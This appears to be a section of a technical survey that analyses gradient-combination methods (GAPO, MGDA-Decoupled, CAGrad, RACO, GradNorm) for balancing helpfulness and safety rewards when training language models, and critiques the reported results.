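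The scales of the reward models also matter, because "equal gains" means equal in each reward model's own units. One point of helpfulness may not be worth the same as one point of safety.

### Rescaling the gradients first

Li and colleagues try to correct the imbalance with gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO), which they built on PPO. GAPO divides each objective gradient by a power p of its own length before it solves the minimum-norm problem:

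n_H = g_H / ‖g_H‖^p and n_S = g_S / ‖g_S‖^p

It then uses the shortest weighted average of n_H and n_S as the update. With p = 0, this is plain MGDA. With p = 1, every gradient has length 1. With p = 2, a gradient of length 4 becomes one of length ¼, so the longest gradient becomes the shortest. Li and colleagues test p = 1 and p = 2, using only the gradients of the model's last layer.

Rescaling is older than GAPO. *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) for Pareto-Front Identification* describes an earlier variant, MGDA-II, that computes the direction by making the gradients perpendicular to one another, with a special normalization.

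Two theorems describe what GAPO does. The first states that unless the current point is Pareto stationary, the update has a positive inner product with every objective gradient. Dividing a gradient by a positive number does not change its direction, so MGDA's guarantee carries over. The second concerns relative rates of improvement. For a vanishingly small step, and provided that both weights are strictly between 0 and 1,

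(gain in helpfulness) / (gain in safety) → (‖g_H‖ / ‖g_S‖)^p

The update is perpendicular to n_H − n_S, so it has the same inner product with both rescaled gradients. Undoing the rescaling multiplies each inner product by the original gradient's length to the power p.

Li and colleagues interpret a long gradient as a sign that an objective is underdeveloped, so a larger p directs more of the improvement to the objectives that need it. This is plausible late in training, when an objective that has already been optimized has a short gradient. But a gradient can also be long because the reward model's scores span a wide range.

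### What GAPO reduces to with two rewards

Two further results follow from these formulas, although they are not among the theorems that Li and colleagues state.

With two rewards and p = 1, the solver used by GAPO always returns equal weights. Both rescaled gradients have length 1, so if c is their cosine similarity, the formula for α gives (1 − c) / (2 − 2c), which is ½ for every c below 1. At c = 1 the two vectors are identical, so the weights make no difference. In this case, GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length and averages the results, without any real optimization.

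This shortcut fails with three or more rewards. Suppose two reward models measure helpfulness and have identical gradients, while a third measures safety. Once all three gradients are rescaled to length 1, the solver gives safety half the weight and divides the other half between the two helpfulness gradients. A plain average would give safety a third. With a cosine similarity of −0.71 between the helpfulness and safety gradients, as in the running example, the plain average would lower the safety reward, while the solver's update would raise it.

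Second, with p = 2 GAPO moves in the same direction as PCGrad whenever the two gradients conflict. To see this, substitute g_H / ‖g_H‖² and g_S / ‖g_S‖² into the minimum-norm formula and collect the coefficients of the original gradients. Up to a common factor, they are

1 − (g_H · g_S) / ‖g_H‖² for g_H

1 − (g_H · g_S) / ‖g_S‖² for g_S

These are also the coefficients that PCGrad's two projections produce, 1.25 and 3 in the running example.

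PCGrad and GAPO no longer match when the gradients are compatible, because PCGrad then adds them unchanged while GAPO still solves its minimum-norm problem. With g_H = (4, 0) and g_S = (1, 1), PCGrad's update is (5, 1). GAPO with p = 2 gives helpfulness all the weight and moves along (4, 0), whereas plain MGDA moves along (1, 1).

When the two rewards' gradients conflict, MGDA, GAPO and PCGrad differ only in how they divide the improvement between the rewards. The table gives the gains in the running example for a step of length 1 in each method's direction.

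| Rule | Safety weight relative to helpfulness | Helpfulness gain | Safety gain | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 3.79 | −0.63 | (safety falls) |
| PCGrad, or GAPO with p = 2 | 2.4 | 2.22 | 0.28 | ‖g_H‖² / ‖g_S‖² = 8 |
| GAPO with p = 1 | 2.83 | 1.53 | 0.54 | ‖g_H‖ / ‖g_S‖ = 2.83 |
| MGDA | 3.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1 |

All three corrected weights are in the range 2 to 4. The weight from GAPO with p = 1 is always the geometric mean of the two limits, so it is the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale.

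The exponent also determines the effect of multiplying the safety reward by a weight w. The gain in the original safety reward, relative to the gain in helpfulness, changes by a factor of w^(p − 1). A larger weight reduces this relative gain when p = 0, has no effect when p = 1, and increases it in proportion to w when p = 2. PCGrad therefore responds to reward weights as a developer would expect, as long as the gradients conflict. GAPO with p = 1 is unaffected by the weights, so developers can't use them to steer it, but this is useful when the scales of the two reward models are arbitrary.

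### Adding the developer's weights

Li and colleagues address the missing priorities with a second method, P-GAPO. The developer chooses positive weights λ_H and λ_S that add up to 1, and the update is

λ_H · g_H / ‖g_H‖ + λ_S · g_S / ‖g_S‖

P-GAPO takes a weighted sum of gradients that all have length 1, without solving a minimum-norm problem. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it is identical to GAPO with p = 1.

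Other weights do not guarantee that every reward improves. With two conflicting gradients, both rewards rise only if λ_S / λ_H is between |cos| and 1/|cos|, where cos is the gradients' cosine similarity. In the running example, the helpfulness weight must be between 0.41 and 0.59. Li and colleagues trained models with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, none of which would raise both rewards in the example. At a weight of 0.6, both rewards rise only if the cosine similarity is above −0.67, and at 0.8 only if it is above −0.25.

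This is not necessarily a defect, because a developer who wants a model at the safer end of the Pareto front has to accept some loss of helpfulness. But P-GAPO should be judged as a way of setting weights, since it doesn't avoid harm to either objective.

The appendix to the GAPO paper gives a different update rule from the main text. It applies the solved weights to the original losses without dividing the gradients by their lengths. With p = 1 and two rewards, the weights are always ½, so this rule is an ordinary equal-weight sum. With p = 2, it would lower safety in the running example. The appendix also gives the KL penalty opposite signs in the two rewards, so the safety reward increases as the policy moves away from the reference model. This is probably a slip, perhaps left over from a formula for costs, but it would create conflict that comes from neither reward model. Anyone reimplementing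 GAPO should follow the main text, though it is not certain which version produced the published scores.

### Preference pairs without reinforcement learning

Vári-Kakas and colleagues apply the minimum-norm idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a reward model and without sampling new responses. For a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

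L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where π_ref is the frozen starting model and σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models, with β log(π_θ / π_ref) in place of the reward. Lowering it makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that model.

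To train on several objectives, the developer builds a set of preference pairs for each one and computes a loss and its gradient from each set. A rule such as MGDA can then combine the gradients. Training lowers losses here instead of raising rewards, but the algebra is the same once the gradients' signs are reversed.

### Dividing by the loss

Vári-Kakas and colleagues object that giving every gradient a length of 1, as GAPO does with p = 1, treats finished and unfinished objectives alike. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each objective's gradient by its current loss, solves the minimum-norm problem for these rescaled gradients, and applies the resulting weights to the original gradients.

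The solver gives more weight to shorter vectors, so an objective gets a larger weight if its loss is high relative to the length of its gradient. Vári-Kakas and colleagues interpret this ratio, L / ‖∇L‖, as a rough estimate of the distance to the minimum. The estimate assumes that the lowest achievable loss is near zero, which is doubtful for preference data because no model can fit all the pairs when annotators disagree about similar responses.

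On a two-parameter problem, MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the shared minimum in 265 steps. MGDA with gradients scaled to length 1 took 319 steps to get that close. GroupDRO, which raises the weights of objectives with high losses and does not use the angles between gradients, took 823 steps.

The method is the same as plain MGDA at the start of DPO training and differs from it only once the losses differ from one another. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and dividing all the gradients by the same number does not change the weights.

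When the losses differ, MGDA-Decoupled can make one objective worse, which MGDA is meant to prevent. The minimum-norm guarantee holds for the weighted average of the rescaled gradients, but the method applies those weights to the original gradients. If the gradients in the running example came from two DPO losses, both objectives would improve only while the safety loss was between about 0.64 and 1.18 times the helpfulness loss. If the safety loss were half the helpfulness loss, safety would have a relative weight of 1.5, below the lower limit of 2, and would get worse.

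Applying the weights to the rescaled gradients would restore the guarantee. Both losses would then fall by the same percentage at each step, because dividing a gradient by its loss gives the gradient of the loss's logarithm. Vári-Kakas and colleagues chose the decoupled version and did not include this alternative in their comparison.

### Results on UltraFeedback

The language-model experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Every response is rated from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. For each objective, Vári-Kakas and colleagues kept the pairs of responses whose ratings differed. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2b-it (2.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (0.5 billion), for one pass over the data.

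They compared MGDA-Decoupled with equal weights, GroupDRO, MGDA on gradients of length 1, and CDPO, which adds up the four ratings and runs ordinary DPO on the totals. GPT-4o then compared each model's responses to about 15,000 test prompts with the highest-rated response in the dataset. The table shows the net win rate (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) for overall quality.

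| Method | Gemma-2-2b-it | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| CDPO | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA, gradients of length 1 | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled had the best overall result on both Gemma and Qwen. Every method made a statistically significant improvement over the starting Qwen model, but only MGDA-Decoupled did so on Gemma. It also scored higher than equal weights on each of the four objectives on both models, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues take as a sign that it gets closer to the Pareto front.

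However, MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights by only 1.2 points overall on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen, and by only 0.3 to 1.4 points on the individual objectives. With 15,000 prompts, sampling error alone is about 0.8 points for a single net win rate on Gemma. The significance tests compared each method only with the starting model, so they do not establish that MGDA-Decoupled is better than equal weights. MGDA on gradients of length 1 did no better than equal weights on either model.

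The choice of baselines also limits the comparison. The paper tests plain MGDA on the two-parameter problem but not in the language-model experiments, and no baseline used tuned weights. The paper also gives two different learning rates, 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the text and 1 × 10⁻⁷ in the list of settings.

The gradients may rarely have conflicted, because honesty and truthfulness probably overlap a lot and all the preference pairs came from the same pool of responses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains where objectives are more opposed, as with helpfulness and harmlessness, but they did not test this, and harmlessness was not one of the four objectives.

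Moving MGDA-Decoupled from DPO to reinforcement learning with reward models would also require a substitute for the loss. A DPO loss has a lower limit of zero, but the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so dividing a gradient by the average reward would give weights that depend on where that zero is set.

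## How do conflict-averse updates stay near the weighted sum?

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), designed by Liu and colleagues, starts from the average of the objective gradients and moves a limited distance away from it, in the direction that most helps the objective that would gain least. This limit keeps the update close enough to the average gradient to keep improving the average objective. MGDA also maximizes the smallest gain, but without reference to the average.

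### The ball around the average gradient

Let g_0 = (g_H + g_S) / 2 be the average gradient. CAGrad chooses the update d that solves

maximize min( g_H · d, g_S · d ) subject to ‖d − g_0‖ ≤ c‖g_0‖

The constraint confines d to a ball around the average gradient. The developer sets the radius through c, normally between 0 and 1.

The vector d has one entry for every model parameter, so solving for it directly is impractical. Liu and colleagues derive an equivalent dual problem with only one unknown weight per objective. For two rewards, write g_w = α g_H + (1 − α) g_S. CAGrad finds the α between 0 and 1 that minimizes

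g_w · g_0 + c‖g_0‖‖g_w‖

and then sets

d = g_0 + c‖g_0‖ · g_w / ‖g_w‖

The correction added to g_0 always has length c‖g_0‖, and α determines only its direction. The minimum of the dual problem equals the smaller of the two first-order gains and can be negative.

At c = 0 the update is the plain average. As c grows, the term with ‖g_w‖ dominates the dual problem, so g_w approaches the shortest weighted average and the update turns toward MGDA's direction.

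In the running example, the average gradient is (1.5, 0.5), with length 1.58. For every c below 1, the solver puts all the weight on safety, so the correction points along g_S. With c = 0.5, the update is about (0.94, 1.06). Its inner product is 3.76 with the helpfulness gradient and 0.12 with the safety gradient, so safety barely rises. With c = 0.4, the update is (1.05, 0.95) and safety still falls. The table gives the gains for a step of length 1.

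| c | Safety weight relative to helpfulness | Helpfulness gain | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 1 | 3.79 | −0.63 |
| 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.97 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.12 | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 2.79 | 1.59 | 0.52 |
| Very large (MGDA) | 3.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

CAGrad can therefore lower a reward even when another direction would raise both. If the average gradient opposes one of two rewards, both rise only when c exceeds the absolute cosine similarity between the average and that reward's gradient, which is 0.45 in the example. This threshold is never higher than the absolute cosine similarity of the two reward gradients, because the average lies between them. Both rewards are thus sure to rise if the cosine similarity of g_H and g_S is above −0.8 when c = 0.8, or above −0.4 when c = 0.4.

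### Why the radius must stay below 1

Every vector in the ball has an inner product of at least (1 − c)‖g_0‖² with the average gradient. If c is below 1, a small enough step therefore always improves the average objective, unless g_0 is already zero. For a step size η of at most 1/L, where L is the maximum curvature, Liu and colleagues show that each step improves the average by at least

(η/2)(1 − c²)‖g_0‖²

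If the average objective has a finite limit, it cannot improve forever, so g_0 must shrink to zero and CAGrad converges to a stationary point of that objective. Liu and colleagues call this point a minimum in their abstract, but for a neural network their theorem establishes only that it is stationary. The bound on the number of steps grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c²), which is 1.33 at c = 0.5 and 5.3 at c = 0.9. At c = 1 the ball reaches the zero vector, so CAGrad can stop at Pareto stationary points where the average could still improve.

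This guarantee requires CAGrad to lower one reward in some cases. Suppose the gradients are exactly opposite, with g_H = (4, 0) and g_S = (−1, 0). PCGrad and MGDA both stop. CAGrad with c = 0.5 moves along (0.75, 0), which raises helpfulness and lowers safety, because the average gradient still points that way. A developer who regards the average as the true objective would want this step, but one who needs safety never to fall would not.

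Training on the plain average has the same kind of guarantee, so the theorem is no reason to expect a better final model from CAGrad. Liu and colleagues argue for CAGrad based on the path that training takes. In a two-parameter problem with a steep valley, gradient descent on the average got stuck from two of five starting points, while CAGrad, PCGrad and MGDA all reached the Pareto front. Where PCGrad and MGDA ended on the front depended on where they started.

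### Results in vision and robotics

Liu and colleagues measured how much worse one shared network did than a separate network for each task. On NYU-v2, the indoor-scene dataset, the average drop was 5.6% with equal weights, 4.0% with PCGrad and 0.2% with CAGrad. On CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes, the drops were 22.6%, 18.3% and 11.6%.

Changing the weights achieved much of the same improvement. With uncertainty weighting, an existing method that adjusts task weights during training, the weighted sum's drop was 0.75% on NYU-v2 and 9.5% on CityScapes. On CityScapes, this was better than CAGrad with equal task weights at all four values of c compared. On NYU-v2, CAGrad with c of 0.6 or 0.8 did better than uncertainty weighting alone.

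Staying near a weighted sum helps when one objective matters most, as an image-classification experiment by Liu and colleagues illustrates. They trained on 500 labeled images, with two auxiliary objectives computed from unlabeled ones. The weighted sum reached 67.1% accuracy and CAGrad 68.3%, but MGDA reached only 49.3% because it neglected the main classification task.

The reinforcement learning results come from Meta-World's simulated robot tasks. On the 10-task set, CAGrad's success rate was 83%, compared with 72% for PCGrad and 49% for a shared policy trained without either. On the 50-task set, the rates were 52%, 50% and 36%, and the gap between CAGrad and PCGrad was within the standard error. Liu and colleagues selected c from three values for each set. Yu and colleagues had reported that PCGrad solved all 10 tasks, so these scores depend heavily on the training setup.

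### User weights and clipping in RACO

Liu and colleagues noted that g_0 could be the gradient of some objective other than the average, but left this to future work. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an oral paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses this option to train language models. Its method, RACO, computes a DPO loss for each objective from that objective's preference pairs, so it needs no reward models.

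The user supplies weights w_H and w_S that add up to 1, and the ball is centered on the weighted gradient

g_0 = w_H g_H + w_S g_S

RACO then solves CAGrad's dual problem for two correction weights, p_H and p_S. With two objectives, this only requires solving a quadratic equation and checking the endpoints. Chen and colleagues found that these weights could strongly favor the objective the user cared about less. They therefore clip each correction weight at the user's weight for that objective, so p_H becomes min(p_H, w_H) and p_S becomes min(p_S, w_S). RACO combines the gradients using the clipped weights, rescales the result to length c‖g_0‖ and adds it to g_0. This clipping is unrelated to PPO's clipping of token probabilities.

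If helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and safety a weight of 0.8 in the running example, with c = 0.4, the weighted gradient is (0, 0.8), which raises safety at a rate of 0.8 and leaves helpfulness unchanged. CAGrad without clipping gives correction weights of 0.32 and 0.68, and each reward rises at a rate of 0.83. Clipping lowers the helpfulness correction weight to 0.2. Helpfulness then rises at 0.22 and safety at 1.06, which is closer to the priorities the user set.

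Clipping does not limit the correction when the solver puts all the weight on one objective. In the same example with equal user weights, the solver gives safety all the weight. Clipping reduces that weight from 1 to 0.5, but the rescaling restores the correction to its full length, so the update doesn't change. Chen and colleagues note this exception in their proof, and it qualifies their claim that clipping prevents any objective from receiving more than its assigned importance.

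If the clipped combination is zero, RACO uses g_0 alone. An objective whose gradient vanishes on a minibatch therefore doesn't halt training under RACO, although it would under MGDA.

### What RACO's theorems establish

The convergence theorem assumes that each loss has bounded curvature, that c is below 1 and that the step size is at most 1/ℓ_w, where ℓ_w is the weighted sum of the curvature bounds. Let L_w be the weighted loss. After T steps, the smallest squared gradient of L_w encountered so far is at most

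2 L_w(θ_0) / ( η(1 − c²)T )

Any point that RACO training converges to is stationary for the weighted loss, and therefore also Pareto stationary. In this sense RACO, unlike MGDA, respects the user's weights.

The proof uses only the length of the correction. A correction of the same length in a random direction would satisfy the theorem too, and ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss, with c = 0, has a better bound. The proof also assumes exact gradients, although the algorithm estimates them from minibatches.

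According to a second theorem, clipping can accelerate training with two objectives. The result concerns a lower bound on how much one step reduces the weighted loss, which is at least as good with clipping as without it. The bound improves as the correction becomes more parallel to g_0, so in this analysis clipping is a partial return to the weighted sum. The bound would be best with an exactly parallel correction, which would amount to gradient descent on the weighted loss with a larger step.

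Chen and colleagues' numerical example fits this reading. It has two fully conflicting objectives with user weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

| Method | First loss after 100 steps | Second loss after 100 steps | Weighted loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Clipped CAGrad | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Plain descent on the weighted loss finished with the lowest weighted loss. Clipping brought CAGrad closer to that result and to the user's weights, but it lost the improvement in both losses at the first step. After that step, CAGrad without clipping had lowered the losses from 1.41 to 1.39 and from 0.41 to 0.39. With clipping, it had raised the first loss to 1.51, a larger increase than with plain descent.

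### Summarization experiments

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with two other methods that need no reward model. One trains on the weighted sum of the DPO losses, and the other, AMoPO, adapts the weights of several preference losses during training. All three used full-parameter training at the same five weightings, with the first objective's weight ranging from 0.2 to 0.8.

The first task was to summarize Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. For each pair of summaries, the quality label came from human judgments of which was better, and the conciseness label always favored the shorter one. The two labels were opposite in 60% of the 92,858 examples. The models were Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

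RACO had the best trade-off curve on both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama's quality measure, but only RACO also improved conciseness. These measures show how strongly a model prefers the winning summary in 2,000 held-out pairs, not how good its own summaries are. When the two labels for a pair disagree, its two scores add up to 1, so any joint improvement has to come from pairs whose labels agree.

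A second task had quality and faithfulness to the source as its objectives, and two automated judges rated the summaries generated for 2,000 test posts. RACO again had the better curve on both models, with the largest advantage at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Chen and colleagues present these results as plots, without numerical scores or estimates of variation between training runs.

In the quality–conciseness task, clipping helped most at the same extreme weights and made little difference at 0.5. Results on Qwen changed little for c between 0.35 and 0.45, though larger values led to slightly better quality and longer summaries.

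### Safety experiments and tuning

The safety experiments used helpfulness and harmlessness labels from BeaverTails, a collection of potentially harmful prompts with paired responses. Chen and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Separate reward and cost models scored the responses, and RACO achieved a better trade-off in each case. GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's responses with those of each baseline, with instructions to prioritize harmlessness.

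With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53.0% and 76.5% of these comparisons across the four models. Over all three weights tested, its win rate fell below 50% in 6 of 24 matchups, all on Qwen's base model or Gemma's instruction-tuned model at helpfulness weights of 0.2 or 0.5. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to RACO giving up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness, a trade this judge would not reward.

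Most of the win rates are weak evidence individually. The reported percentages fit a test set of 166 prompts, or 83 with ties counted as half, which would put the standard error at roughly 4 to 5 points. More than half of the 24 rates are within 8 points of 50%.

One example shows the difference RACO can make at a helpfulness weight of 0.8. A user announced a plan to break someone's bicycle brakes. The Gemma base model trained with AMoPO called it a great plan. The model trained with the weighted loss advised against it, but then suggested that the other person might be new to bike maintenance. The model trained with RACO refused clearly and suggested talking to the person.

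Chen and colleagues report no separate tuning for the weighted-loss baseline, which ran at the same five weights as RACO and used the training library's default settings unless otherwise specified. RACO had an extra setting, c, which they searched over for each model, choosing 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for both base models. The same weight can also produce a different balance between objectives under each method, so a win at one weight may only mean that the judge preferred the winning method's balance.

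### Using the rule with reward models

Both CAGrad and RACO's clipping take gradients as input, so a developer can replace the DPO gradients with policy gradients from a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model. The center of the ball is then the policy gradient of the user's weighted reward, provided that the advantages are linear in the rewards. Fang and colleagues used CAGrad as a baseline for ORPG, but RACO's experiments did not use reinforcement learning.

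As with MGDA, the result would depend on each reward model's scale, because rescaling one reward can change which objective counts as worst served. The developer would have to choose those scales before the user's weights had a clear meaning.

RACO's convergence theorem also doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, because it covers losses on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas a reinforcement learning policy generates new responses as it changes. In addition, the bound relies on DPO losses never falling below zero, so a version for rewards would need an upper limit on the expected weighted reward.

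## How can the size of each reward's gradient be balanced?

One reward can dominate training even when the gradients do not conflict. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is g_H = (4, 0) and the safety gradient is g_S = (0, 1), which are perpendicular. A step along their sum, (4, 1), raises both rewards. Helpfulness gains 97% as much as it would from a step of the same length along its own gradient, but safety gains only 24% as much. PCGrad does not correct this imbalance because it only changes gradients that conflict.

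Even when one gradient dominates, the plain sum of the gradients is the steepest direction for the total reward, so the dominance is a problem only if the gradient's length reflects something other than the reward's importance. It may reflect the scale of the scores, for example. In *GradNorm*, Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained a network on two regression tasks of the same form whose outputs differed in scale by a factor of 100. With equal weights, the large-scale task kept the network from learning the other one.

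In RLHF, multiplying the helpfulness scores by ten makes the helpfulness gradient ten times as long, unless the developer normalizes each reward's advantages. Normalization removes the effect of scale, but the gradients can still differ in length. For instance, a reward's gradient is short if its high-scoring responses have little in common, because their contributions partly cancel.

### The GradNorm rule

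GradNorm adjusts one weight per objective during training so that slower objectives get longer gradients. It works with losses, which fall as the network improves. At each step it computes the weighted norm of each objective's gradient,

G_i = w_i ‖∇L_i‖

and the average of these norms, Ḡ. To save computation, it usually measures the gradients only at the last layer that all the tasks share.

It then estimates how quickly each objective is learning. The loss ratio L_i(t) / L_i(0) is the current loss divided by the loss at the start of training. Dividing this ratio by its average over all objectives gives the relative ratio k_i, which is above 1 for an objective that is learning more slowly than average. The target for each weighted norm is

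Ḡ · k_i^α

where the exponent α determines how strongly GradNorm favors slow objectives.

GradNorm updates the weights with a gradient step to reduce the total distance between the norms and their targets, Σ |G_i − Ḡ · k_i^α|. It treats the targets as constants in this step because the weights could otherwise drift toward zero. It then rescales the weights to sum to the number of objectives.

Suppose the gradients are g_H = (4, 0) and g_S = (1, 1), with lengths 4 and 1.41. The helpfulness loss has fallen to 50% of its starting value and the safety loss to 90%. Dividing these ratios by their average, 0.7, gives k = 0.71 for helpfulness and k = 1.29 for safety. With α = 1, the weights settle at 0.33 for helpfulness and 1.67 for safety, which makes the weighted safety gradient 1.8 times as long as the weighted helpfulness gradient.

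The best value of α depends on the tasks. Chen and colleagues used 0.12 for their nearly identical regression tasks and 1.5 for indoor scenes. Very large values pushed some weights too close to zero and made the updates unstable.

### Equal norms at α = 0

At α = 0, the loss ratios drop out and every objective has the same target, Ḡ. If the gradients stay fixed, the weights settle where w_H‖g_H‖ = w_S‖g_S‖, so each weight is inversely proportional to the length of its gradient. The update is then a multiple of

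g_H / ‖g_H‖ + g_S / ‖g_S‖

This is a sum of unit gradients, and it points in the same direction as GAPO's update with p = 1 and two rewards. For the gradients (4, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.52 and 1.48, and the update is (3.57, 1.48), which bisects the angle between them.

GradNorm keeps the sum of the weights fixed to avoid changing the learning rate, but the length of the update can still change. In this example, it falls from 5.10 under the plain sum to 3.86 under GradNorm. Each weighted gradient has a length equal to the harmonic mean of the original lengths, which is 2.09 here. If the safety gradient shrank to a tenth of its length, that mean would fall to 0.27 and the update would shrink too.

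In practice, GradNorm's weights lag behind the gradients because they change only slightly at each step. This helps when every response in a minibatch has the same safety score and the safety gradient is zero. MGDA would make no update in that case. Starting from equal weights, GradNorm with a weight learning rate of 0.025 and a plain gradient step would lower the helpfulness weight to about 0.95 and raise the safety weight to about 1.05, so the policy would still learn from the helpfulness reward. But a long run of such minibatches would keep shifting weight toward safety.

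GradNorm also ignores the angle between the gradients. With two rewards, this does little harm at α = 0, since the sum of two unit gradients raises both rewards unless the gradients are exactly opposite. At other values of α, the update can lower one of them. If the safety gradient in the example were (−1, 1), the weights 0.33 and 1.67 would give an update of (−0.36, 1.67), which lowers helpfulness.

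### Adapting GradNorm to GRPO

Lu and Jiang adapted GradNorm to language models as one of the baselines in their study of multi-objective training. The procedure in their appendix starts with a weight of 1 for every reward and repeats these steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt, score them on every reward and compute the quantities GRPO needs.
2. Compute a separate surrogate loss and gradient for each reward, including the KL and entropy terms in each.
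3. In the first iteration, store each reward's loss as its reference value, L_i(0).
4. Measure the gradient norms and use the loss ratios to set a target for each weighted norm.
5. Move the weights toward the targets, then renormalize them.
6. Update the policy with the weighted sum of the gradients.

Lu and Jiang set α to 1.5 and the weight learning rate to 0.025, the values that Chen and colleagues used for indoor scenes.

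The loss ratio does not work well for GRPO. A squared error falls toward zero as a network learns, so its ratio to the starting value is a reasonable measure of progress. A GRPO surrogate does not fall this way. At the first gradient step on a batch, ρ is 1 for every token, so the surrogate is just the average advantage. GRPO centers the advantages within each group, so this average is zero when every response has equal weight.

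For example, suppose the safety reward is 0 or 1 and the model samples four responses. If one is safe, the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If three are safe, they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Both sets average zero, although three times as many responses are safe in the second case.

The KL penalty does not fix this. It is zero at the start, when the policy equals the reference model, and later it adds the same amount to every reward's loss. Step 3 therefore stores a reference loss of about zero, and step 4 divides one near-zero number by another. Taking several gradient steps on a batch moves the surrogate away from zero, but its value then reflects how far the policy has moved on that batch and is a poor measure of progress since training began.

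Some implementations average over tokens instead of responses, so longer responses count for more. If a 100-token response has an advantage of 1 and a 300-token response has an advantage of −1, the average is −0.5. This average reflects the relationship between length and reward. Its sign can differ between rewards, so GradNorm could raise a negative number to the power 1.5, which does not give a real number.

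Lu and Jiang's pseudocode for GradNorm has no safeguard against zero or negative losses. Their implementation must have avoided undefined values, since they report GradNorm results. They do include a safeguard for FAMO, another baseline that sets weights from losses, by placing a floor 1.0 below each reward's first loss and measuring later losses from that floor.

The same fix would stop GradNorm from dividing by zero. But surrogate losses stay near zero, so every shifted ratio would stay near 1, all the targets would be almost equal, and GradNorm would behave roughly as if α were 0. Lu and Jiang's GradNorm runs may mostly have tested equal gradient norms, or weights driven partly by noise, so they are weak evidence about balancing learning rates between rewards.

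### Tracking rewards instead of losses

A better measure of progress would use the rewards themselves. Let R_i(t) be the average score on reward i at step t, and let R_i* be a target score. The loss ratio could become the share of the initial shortfall that remains:

(R_i* − R_i(t)) / (R_i* − R_i(0))

If both rewards have a target of 1, and helpfulness has risen from 0.4 to 0.7 and safety from 0.8 to 0.82, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.9. These are the ratios in the earlier example, so GradNorm with α = 1 would give safety about five times the weight of helpfulness. The ratio does not depend on the reward model's scale or zero point, as long as the target is in the same units as the scores.

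The target is harder to choose. Unlike a rule-based reward between 0 and 1, a learned reward model has no obvious maximum, and scores far above those in its training data may not mean better responses. A developer would have to pick a target for each reward, and these choices would affect the balance between the rewards.

A reward that starts near its target causes another problem. In Lu and Jiang's safety data, a toxicity classifier gave an average harmlessness score of 0.999 before training. The initial shortfall was 0.001, so small fluctuations would change the ratio a lot. If the score stayed at 0.999, the ratio would stay at 1 while the other ratios fell, and harmlessness would gain weight despite having almost no room to improve.

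Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with a dataset of face images, in which the network had to locate facial landmarks, such as the eyes and nose, and classify attributes such as gender. The network always ended up predicting the most common label for glasses and for head pose. They note that GradNorm would tend to keep raising the weights of such stuck tasks, and suggest detecting these tasks and removing them from the weight update.

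Even with a good target, GradNorm would compare the rewards only with each other. It would reduce the safety weight whenever safety was improving faster than helpfulness, even if the model was still harmful. Safe RLHF's multiplier, by contrast, keeps rising as long as the average cost is above the limit.

### Dynamic reward weighting

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also changes the weights during training, but aims to direct effort to the objectives with the most potential for improvement. It proposes one method for developers who have chosen weights and another, which uses gradients, for developers who have not.

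The gradient-based method estimates how much training on each objective contributes to the model's overall performance, then shifts weight accordingly. To first order, a small step along one objective's gradient raises the total of all objectives in proportion to the inner product of that gradient with the sum of the gradients. If the helpfulness gradient is (4, 0) and the safety gradient is (1, 1), the sum is (5, 1), and the inner products are 20 for helpfulness and 6 for safety. A rule that gave more weight to objectives with larger inner products would favor the longer gradient in this example, whereas GradNorm at α = 0 favors the shorter one.

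Lu and colleagues tested the gradient-based method on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B and GRPO, using rewards for correct answers, short responses and clear step-by-step reasoning. They compared it with three preset fixed weightings, which were accuracy-focused, balanced and efficiency-focused. They report that the Pareto fronts from their method dominated those from fixed weights on all three objectives, and that it needed fewer training steps. Because the fixed weights were presets, the comparison does not show how tuned weights would have performed.

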